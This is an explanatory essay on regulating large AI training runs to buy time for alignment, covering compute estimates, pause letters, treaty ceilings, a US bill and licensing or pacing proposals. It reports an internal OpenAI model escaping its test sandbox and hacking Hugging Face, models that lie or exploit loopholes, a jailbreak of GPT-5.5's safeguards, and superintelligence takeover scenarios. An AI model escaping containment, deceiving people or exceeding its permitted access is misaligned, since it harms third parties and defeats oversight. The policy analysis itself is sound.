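# Regulating Large AI Training Runs to Help Solve Alignment

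## Training runs, alignment and how regulation could connect them

Regulating AI training runs means putting legal conditions on the computations that produce the most capable AI models. A government might forbid runs above a certain size, license them, or only require developers to report them. One argument for such rules is that companies may build much more powerful AI systems before researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Critics doubt that the rules would help with alignment, and some expect them to make matters worse.

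### What happens in a training run

The AI models at issue are very long lists of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets these numbers. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text, and the computer compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens in a long, general stage called pretraining, which produces a model that has broad knowledge but mostly just continues text.

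Post-training turns that model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on chosen examples, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks such as programming problems, where software can check the results and reward success. The last two methods are forms of reinforcement learning. Much practical alignment work happens during post-training because that is when developers shape how the model behaves.

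Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much computation to pretrain as to post-train, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. Around September 2024, researchers developed methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and these methods made extra post-training worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a model that cost $20 million to pretrain could match one that cost $200 million, with $2 million spent on post-training in each case. The tenfold figure is rough and varies with the test, but the reduction probably explains why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

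Each use of a model after training is called inference. A single request takes far less computation than a training run, but hundreds of millions of users send many requests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that the total computation for inference over a model's life can exceed that for training by several orders of magnitude. A rule about training runs does not cover inference.

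All of this runs on specialised chips, which developers link by the thousand in a data centre to work on one model. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes, and take around two years to build. Training runs appeal to regulators partly because, at this scale, few organisations can afford one.

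### Counting the computation

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs per second. FLOP is like the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP/s is like its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

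For a language model, a short formula gives the approximate total:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to change the parameter then takes about twice as many, or four more.

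For a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) trained on 15 trillion tokens of text (1.5 × 10¹³), C ≈ 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took a similar 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its parameter count and the size of its dataset.

One A100 at full speed would need more than 3,600 years for the run in the example. Developers therefore use many chips, none of which sustains its full speed, because each spends time waiting for data and for other chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that Nvidia's H800 chips achieve between 15 and 35 per cent of their peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s during pretraining and cost $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, the example run would take between 29 and 67 million chip-hours, or two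 to nearly five months on 20,000 chips, and would cost between $43 million and $200 million.

In the formula 6ND, N should count only the parameters used to process each token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for any one token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. The formula also covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates long attempts at a task before its parameters are adjusted, so a developer has to count the compute for that stage separately.

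In laws and proposals, "training run" usually means the final one. Before that run, a company tries out ideas in smaller experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with all spending on research computation at three companies. The final runs took 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. These are shares of spending, with wide error bars, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, but most of the research computation still lies outside the final run.

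### How large the runs have become

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, those at or near the top in general capability, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers increased compute by linking more chips, buying better ones and training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. Training costs have risen more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year.

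The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models. Epoch inferred most of them from hardware, benchmark scores or remarks by company staff, so the second digit is unreliable.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
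| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | none published |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | none published |

Grok 4's training run is the largest for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure, and the model is well over a year old. Epoch AI gives no figures for the leading closed-weight models of 2026. If the fivefold growth had continued from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but this estimate extrapolates from the Grok 4 figure, which is itself speculative.

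The blanks exist because C ≈ 6ND requires N and D, which some developers now withhold. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The public can therefore describe the growth of training runs quite well up to the middle of 2025 but has to guess after that. Governments know more only where a law or an agreement obliges companies to tell them.

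### Alignment and misuse

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Preventing misuse is a separate problem, because a misused system does what its user wants, but the user wants something harmful. Heim and Koessler make the same distinction when they warn that people may misuse more capable models, or that the models may pursue misaligned objectives.

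Two events of 2026, both involving OpenAI, show the difference. In the first, the worry was a malicious customer. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model with strong hacking skills, and relied on safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards generally, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

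In July, during a test of its hacking ability, an internal OpenAI model broke out of the closed environment meant to contain it and used a swarm of agents to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No malicious customer, or anyone else, had told it to. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 1* that a week passed before OpenAI realised what had happened, and he blamed severe alignment problems together with failures of supervision and infrastructure. OpenAI had lowered the model's safeguards for the test and left it unwatched, so better alignment was one of several things that could have prevented the attack.

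Preventing misuse and solving alignment are separate problems, and a developer could solve one without the other. Perfect customer screening would not stop a model from acting on its own, and a model that faithfully carries out its user's wishes would do so for a criminal too. Limits on training runs are relevant to both problems because greater capability makes both more serious. But showing that a limit would keep hacking tools from criminals does not show that it would help with alignment.

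### Three routes from a rule to better alignment

If governments hold back the largest training runs, the most capable models improve more slowly, and alignment researchers have more time with each generation before the next replaces it. They can look for ways the models misbehave, try remedies, and test whether the remedies hold. At the growth rate that Epoch AI reports, training compute increases by a factor of about 2.2 in six months. The effect of a six-month delay on capability is less certain, because developers also find ways to get more from the same compute. The delay helps only if alignment research makes progress during it that would otherwise not have happened or would have come too late.

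A rule can also allow a developer to train a larger model, or continue a run past some point, only after it shows that its present models and precautions meet a standard. This gives the company a commercial reason to do alignment research that may otherwise delay a product, because the next product cannot go ahead until the work is done. The scheme needs tests that can distinguish an aligned model from one that merely behaves well under examination, and somebody with the authority to refuse permission. The GPT-5.5 case had skilled outside testers but nobody with that authority; as Transformer complained, a company has no obligation to listen to the testers.

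The mildest route is to require information from developers. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, so a government can require advance notice and then ask what the developer has tested and what went wrong. Heim and Koessler regard this as one of the two main functions of a compute threshold, along with making companies put proper resources into understanding the risks. With this information, officials can direct research money, warn others about a failure that one company has seen, or decide that a stricter rule is due. The two stricter routes also depend on this information, because a government cannot limit or license a run it does not know about.

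People align a model by changing how they train it and checking the results, and these rules only change the circumstances in which they do so. Going by Denain and Wu's findings on spending, if a government had stopped only OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, about nine-tenths of the company's spending on research computation could have continued. The company could have used that capacity to study why models deceive or disobey, or to find more efficient training methods for use once the limit ended. The limit by itself does not favour the first use over the second. A licence granted on weak tests would be no better, and might be worse if it persuaded officials that the problem was solved.

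### The open letter of March 2023

The idea reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter was dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of the Mila research institute in Quebec.

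The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They said explicitly that other AI development should continue.

The letter includes all three routes, though the signatories did not sort them that way. The six months were meant to buy time for laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditing, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, which is the principle behind permission on evidence. They also called for regulators who would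 track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and for public funding for technical safety research.

The letter had large gaps as a draft rule. It did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" by a figure in FLOP or a test of capability, so a laboratory would have had to guess whether its next model fell under the pause. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify compliance. Six months was also very little time to invent safety protocols, agree on them and set up the auditing, if companies were to wait for the result before their next run.

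The pause did not happen. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that it used more than twice GPT-4's training compute. Less than two years after the letter, Grok-3 used about twenty times as much as GPT-4. Lawmakers took the information route instead. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 both set compute thresholds that trigger reporting and testing.

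The demand came back in 2026, when more than 1,290 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* after the Hugging Face attack. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By the end of the year, the discussion had turned to measurement. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had proposed tracking its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text, as one way to judge how fast frontier AI is advancing.

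Pacing is a weaker measure than the 2023 signatories wanted, since training would continue at a controlled speed. The Future of Life Institute has meanwhile moved toward stricter limits. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

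## The case for prohibiting training above a fixed limit

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, an AI system substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, but it doesn't specify which training runs a government should forbid. Nobody can tell beforehand which run would produce such a system. Several authors would therefore set a limit on training compute above which nobody in any country may train a model.

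In Time magazine in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He also called for a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved, and wrote that states should be willing to bomb a data centre whose owner broke the rules. He had not signed that month's open letter because he thought the six-month pause it proposed was too little.

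MIRI researchers have since drafted a treaty based on this idea, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce a ceiling worldwide (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, 2025) propose much higher ceilings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in between.

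### Why stop well short of the danger

Nobody can tell from a model's weights why it made a particular choice or what it will do in a situation unlike its training, and nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues note that users can still jailbreak frontier models, and that the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in a task despite their developers' efforts. Preventing these failures should be easier than aligning a system smarter than its makers. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

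Those faults show that present methods are unreliable. They are weaker evidence that researchers will still lack good methods when superintelligence becomes possible, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they offer intuitions on this point rather than a full defence. But their argument holds if there is even a serious chance of failure. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

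It is also unclear how large a training run must be to become dangerous, because nobody can confidently predict what a finished model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the abilities it produces, but they settle for limiting compute because developers can estimate it before training starts.

Training a model to find out whether it is dangerous could create the danger that the limit is meant to prevent. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can do harm just by running it, so a government would have to control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive checks. A model that can do AI research might also find more efficient algorithms, which could offset a restriction on chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before AI can automate AI research, some way short of superintelligence.

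Scher and colleagues treat misalignment differently from other dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, because they think humanity could probably survive the others. A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone to prevent people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. A limit that is too low would delay useful technology but could be raised later, whereas one that is too high might lead to human extinction. Because of this difference, and because it is uncertain what scale of training is dangerous, they set the limit well below the level at which they suspect danger.

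A government that accepts these arguments still has to estimate how much risk the ban would remove. A 10 per cent chance of extinction is a strong reason to look for a remedy, but a ban that collapsed after five years, with secret projects under way, would remove much less than 10 points of that risk. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They judge a race to superintelligence to be worse on every count that matters to them, including authoritarian rule, since a private company that aligned a superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely, or that the ban would be much easier to evade, could accept the rest of their reasoning and still reject the ban.

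### How low the ceilings would be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) collected the limits from the four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce such agreements. Their figures for Scher and colleagues match the draft agreement. The other three rows come from their own reading of the proposals, though Koopmanschap also co-wrote the Al Ramiah proposal. "Regulated" means that developers need a licence under the Miotti and Aguirre plans, and that inspectors approve and monitor the work under the Scher plan.

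| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Computing speed prohibited above (FLOP/s) | Computing speed regulated above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100 chips) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

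The lowest proposed ceiling is a thousandth of the highest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up a thousandfold difference in a little over six years, so the people proposing these ceilings disagree a great deal about how near the danger is, or about how much margin to leave.

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit anyone from repeating the training of GPT-4, which used about twenty times that much compute, or of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used nearly ten times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. They deliberately set it below the state of the art to leave a buffer against better algorithms. Arms control treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval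 Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

Existing models would remain in use. Developers have released many of their weights openly, so nobody could recall them all. To prevent people from turning an old model into a much more capable one, Scher and colleagues would also limit further training of any model that predates the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability.

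The ceilings of 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti et al. and Aguirre proposed in 2025 were higher than any training run with a public estimate at the time. Grok 4 had used about half that amount, so companies could have trained models with up to about twice as much compute as Grok 4. But if growth has continued at the same rate since then, the largest run at the end of 2026 is about five times the limit, and the same ceilings may now require companies to cut back.

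Between the two levels in the draft agreement, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would face something close to a licensing system. It would have to report the run before starting and submit all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the data centre, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training techniques on an approved list. An international technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train without permission.

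### What a limit on speed adds

A dishonest developer could promise to stay below the ceiling and then simply keep the chips running. Scher and colleagues therefore also limit how much computing power anyone may hold outside monitored sites, so that an illegal run would take impractically long. Koopmanschap and Barten's table includes limits on speed for Aguirre and for Miotti and colleagues too. The time that a run takes is

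time = C ÷ (S × u)

C is again the training compute, S is the peak speed of the chips, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak they sustain.

A cluster running at full speed at Aguirre's upper limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips, would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach his ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would take about 289 days. Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could finish the same run in about 20 days at that utilisation. The speed limit would therefore give inspectors more than nine months, instead of about three weeks, to notice the run and stop it. Miotti and colleagues propose a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a tenth of Aguirre's, under which the run would take more than three years even at full speed.

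Scher and colleagues apply the same idea to much smaller clusters. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. One H100 performs 989 trillion floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Sixteen reach about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and at 40 per cent utilisation they sustain about 6.3 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

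Scher and colleagues estimate two years in their draft agreement because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and the FP8 format, which uses 8-bit numbers. Chips process these about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. A determined cheat would use the faster format, so two years is the safer figure for planning. That is still long enough that the model would probably be out of date by the time training finished.

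The limits give much less protection against further training of existing models. On the same assumptions, the 16 chips need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the ceiling for such training. A group with half a million dollars of hardware could take an openly released model and pass that ceiling in about ten weeks without owning a cluster large enough to declare. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study, and they mention lowering the cluster limit to eight chips, which would only double the time.

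Better algorithms would erode all these limits. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years to hold capability steady. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to less than one within three years, so inspectors would soon have to look for home computers. Scher and colleagues find that prospect impractical and morally undesirable. They would instead prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, while exempting narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without the restriction, their fixed ceiling would allow more capable AI every year.

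### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

An American bill would ban superintelligence and set a temporary ceiling. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It had no bill number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

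The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's text defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first part of that definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, as well as any that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release for the bill's introduction, which appears in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses only "exceeds". The change could matter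 a lot to a company whose AI system is as good as a person at most mental work, because the earlier wording would have made that system illegal, while the company could argue that the later wording does not.

The pause is separate from the ban. Stan reports that it would apply to "advanced" AI systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

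Epoch AI estimates that every model with a figure in the table of large training runs passed the 10²⁵ line except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fell 3 per cent short. That gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The pause would therefore stop American companies from training almost anything comparable to their current products. Casar said that it would not stop all AI development, which is correct, since it would not cover smaller models.

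Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign, so it is unclear how strictly the list would apply. If the department read it literally, it could forbid models already on sale, since some current models lie to their users, according to Scher and colleagues.

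Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

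Officials could apply the pause before a run begins, because a developer can estimate its compute. They could not apply the permanent ban this way, because it depends on what a finished system can do, which nobody can reliably predict. Once the pause ended, the department would have to judge from a company's plans whether a proposed model might be superintelligent. The bill would then work as a licensing scheme that prohibits superintelligent models. The American government would also have to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would take effect without them.

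### What would end a ban

If a ceiling exists to give researchers time to solve alignment, somebody has to decide when they have solved it, and this is the weakest part of the proposals. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would wait for scientific consensus and public support. Sen. Bernie Sanders cited that condition in March 2026 in the text of an earlier bill, which his office published as *AI Data Center Moratorium*. In September, he and Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their pause on advanced AI could end without any progress on alignment, because it depends on the department having staff and rules.

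Miotti and colleagues aim to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre would have developers build powerful tools for people to use instead. That would make a long wait easier to bear, but it does not settle when the wait should end.

Scher and colleagues go into the most detail, though they call the details open to debate. They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

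- a strong field of alignment research that has successfully solved alignment problems for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, so a government could keep the limit in place even after every alignment researcher was satisfied.

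The first condition is in tension with the argument for the ban. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at high levels of capability, which the ceiling would keep researchers from reaching. Researchers could still study existing models, some trained with hundreds of times more compute than the ceiling allows, and the technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations. But a good record on systems weaker than people would cover only the easier problems.

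The number of trials needed adds to the difficulty. If a method works every time in n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 10 per cent takes about 30 successes in a row, and showing that it is under 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. Scher and colleagues regard 10 per cent as far too high, and note that societies guard strictly against risks hundreds of times less likely. Nobody can run 3,000 independent trials of superintelligence, or survive the failures, so confidence would have to come mostly from understanding how the systems work, with a track record only as support.

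The restrictions might also slow the alignment research that is supposed to allow them to be lifted. A better way to train a model to be honest, for example, would be a new training technique, so under the draft agreement researchers could not use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body added it to the approved list. The body could add alignment methods quickly, but some would probably also make models more useful, and its staff would have to decide whether each one counted as safety work or as forbidden progress.

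Even a scientific consensus would not be enough to lift the ceiling. The United States and China would form the agreement's first executive council, which makes its own decisions by consensus, and each could veto changes proposed by the technical body. If either country preferred to continue the halt, for example because it was behind in AI, it could keep the ceiling where it was. The technical body's director could change the limits alone for up to 30 days, but only where inaction posed a security risk, so in practice these changes would nearly always lower the limits.

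Scher and colleagues answer the objection that the halt would last too long by arguing that nobody knows how hard alignment is. They therefore want an agreement that can last for decades but that leaders can end early if the problem proves easier. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt that it would be enough. They also doubt that AI systems could shorten the halt by doing the alignment research, because the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones might not be safe to rely on.

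They also think the agreement might fail before alignment is solved. Leaders may come to fear a secret project more than an open one, and decide to end the halt and build superintelligence themselves. The ban would then end because enforcement had failed. A country that signed would therefore need to prepare for this outcome as well as for a permanent halt, which would also be bad.

This is a reasonable argument for a treaty with no end date, because a fixed date would release developers whether or not anyone had learned how to align their systems. But it leaves open what evidence a government should accept as enough. A cautious official could always ask for more, since a mistake would do as much harm as it would have on the first day. The fourth condition, a monitored project that proceeds carefully, is the most practical on the list because it does not require proof about superintelligence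 in advance. The project could train somewhat larger models and test them before going further. But its supervisors would need tests good enough to justify each increase, and developers would need the same tests if governments permitted larger runs step by step from the start.

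## The case for permitting larger training runs only on evidence of safety

A government could require a company to show, before training a more capable model, that it could align the model and keep it secure, without setting a fixed limit on the size of training runs. People who favour this approach accept much of what Scher and colleagues say about the weakness of present alignment methods. But they expect researchers to find better methods mainly by working on models near the frontier, and a low limit would stop anyone from training new models of that kind.

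Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best known of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A ceiling stops careful and careless developers at the same point. Amodei also rejects a general halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose the benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

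Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. Rules requiring evidence of safety would partly address this complaint, because outsiders would examine each model. A government could therefore adopt the rules without sharing Amodei's confidence, provided the examinations were good enough to detect a dangerous model.

The approach also spares officials from guessing years ahead how many FLOP are dangerous. They would decide about one run at a time, after seeing the results of the previous one. Training a dangerous model is itself a risk, as Scher and colleagues warn, so the more detailed proposals also require a check before training starts.

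### From licensing to safety cases

Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out an early version in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted safety standards for frontier models, a register so that officials would know who was developing them, and a way to make companies comply. One option was to require companies to get a licence before deploying a frontier model widely, or perhaps before developing it. Governments already license companies in other industries where mistakes can kill people, such as aviation and drug manufacturing.

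Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how a government could introduce this requirement in stages. Companies would first have to notify the government of a large training run. Later, they would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations already do. Eventually a regulator would have to approve each frontier run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and a company could not start a run without showing that the risks were low enough.

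Belfield expected the burden to be light because only a few companies do frontier runs, once or twice a year, and they already plan them at length. That estimate is now out of date. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that in September 2026 OpenAI had a candidate successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after Astra's release, and hoped to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model. A regulator who reviewed every significant stage of training would now have far more decisions to make and much less time for each.

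The events of 2026 also strengthened the argument for checking training as well as release. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the models behind that summer's cyberattacks had not been released to the public, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By September, he wanted to slow the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He said companies would continue training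 under this approach, but would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee, who would check its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and Anthropic immediately committed to admitting them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

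His November essay turns this into an outline for legislation with five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of them at length, and Mynavi News summarises all five:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It publicly discloses serious incidents.
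- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that presents an unacceptable risk to the public.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives them access, so that they can judge whether its precautions are adequate and work as described.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
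- **Pacing.** The government can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Two of the principles would let the government stop a training run. Under testing and auditing, officials would use a defined administrative process to decide whether a particular model or run was too dangerous. Amodei hopes this process would prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Under pacing, the law would set safety standards for levels of capability in advance, so a company would know which standards it had to meet before its next model reached a given level.

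Amodei's blocking power is also weaker than Belfield's pre-approval. Under pre-approval, a run cannot start until the regulator approves it, whereas under a blocking power it can go ahead unless the authority acts, so an overworked agency would let runs through by default. Congress could write either arrangement into the law, and the choice would matter at least as much as the wording of the safety standard.

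### The waiting period

Amodei uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover a wide range of activities. Companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. In the full form of recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should attempt it. He uses the waiting period to separate the routine jobs from the full form.

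After finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait would give human researchers time to study the new model before it influenced the next one.

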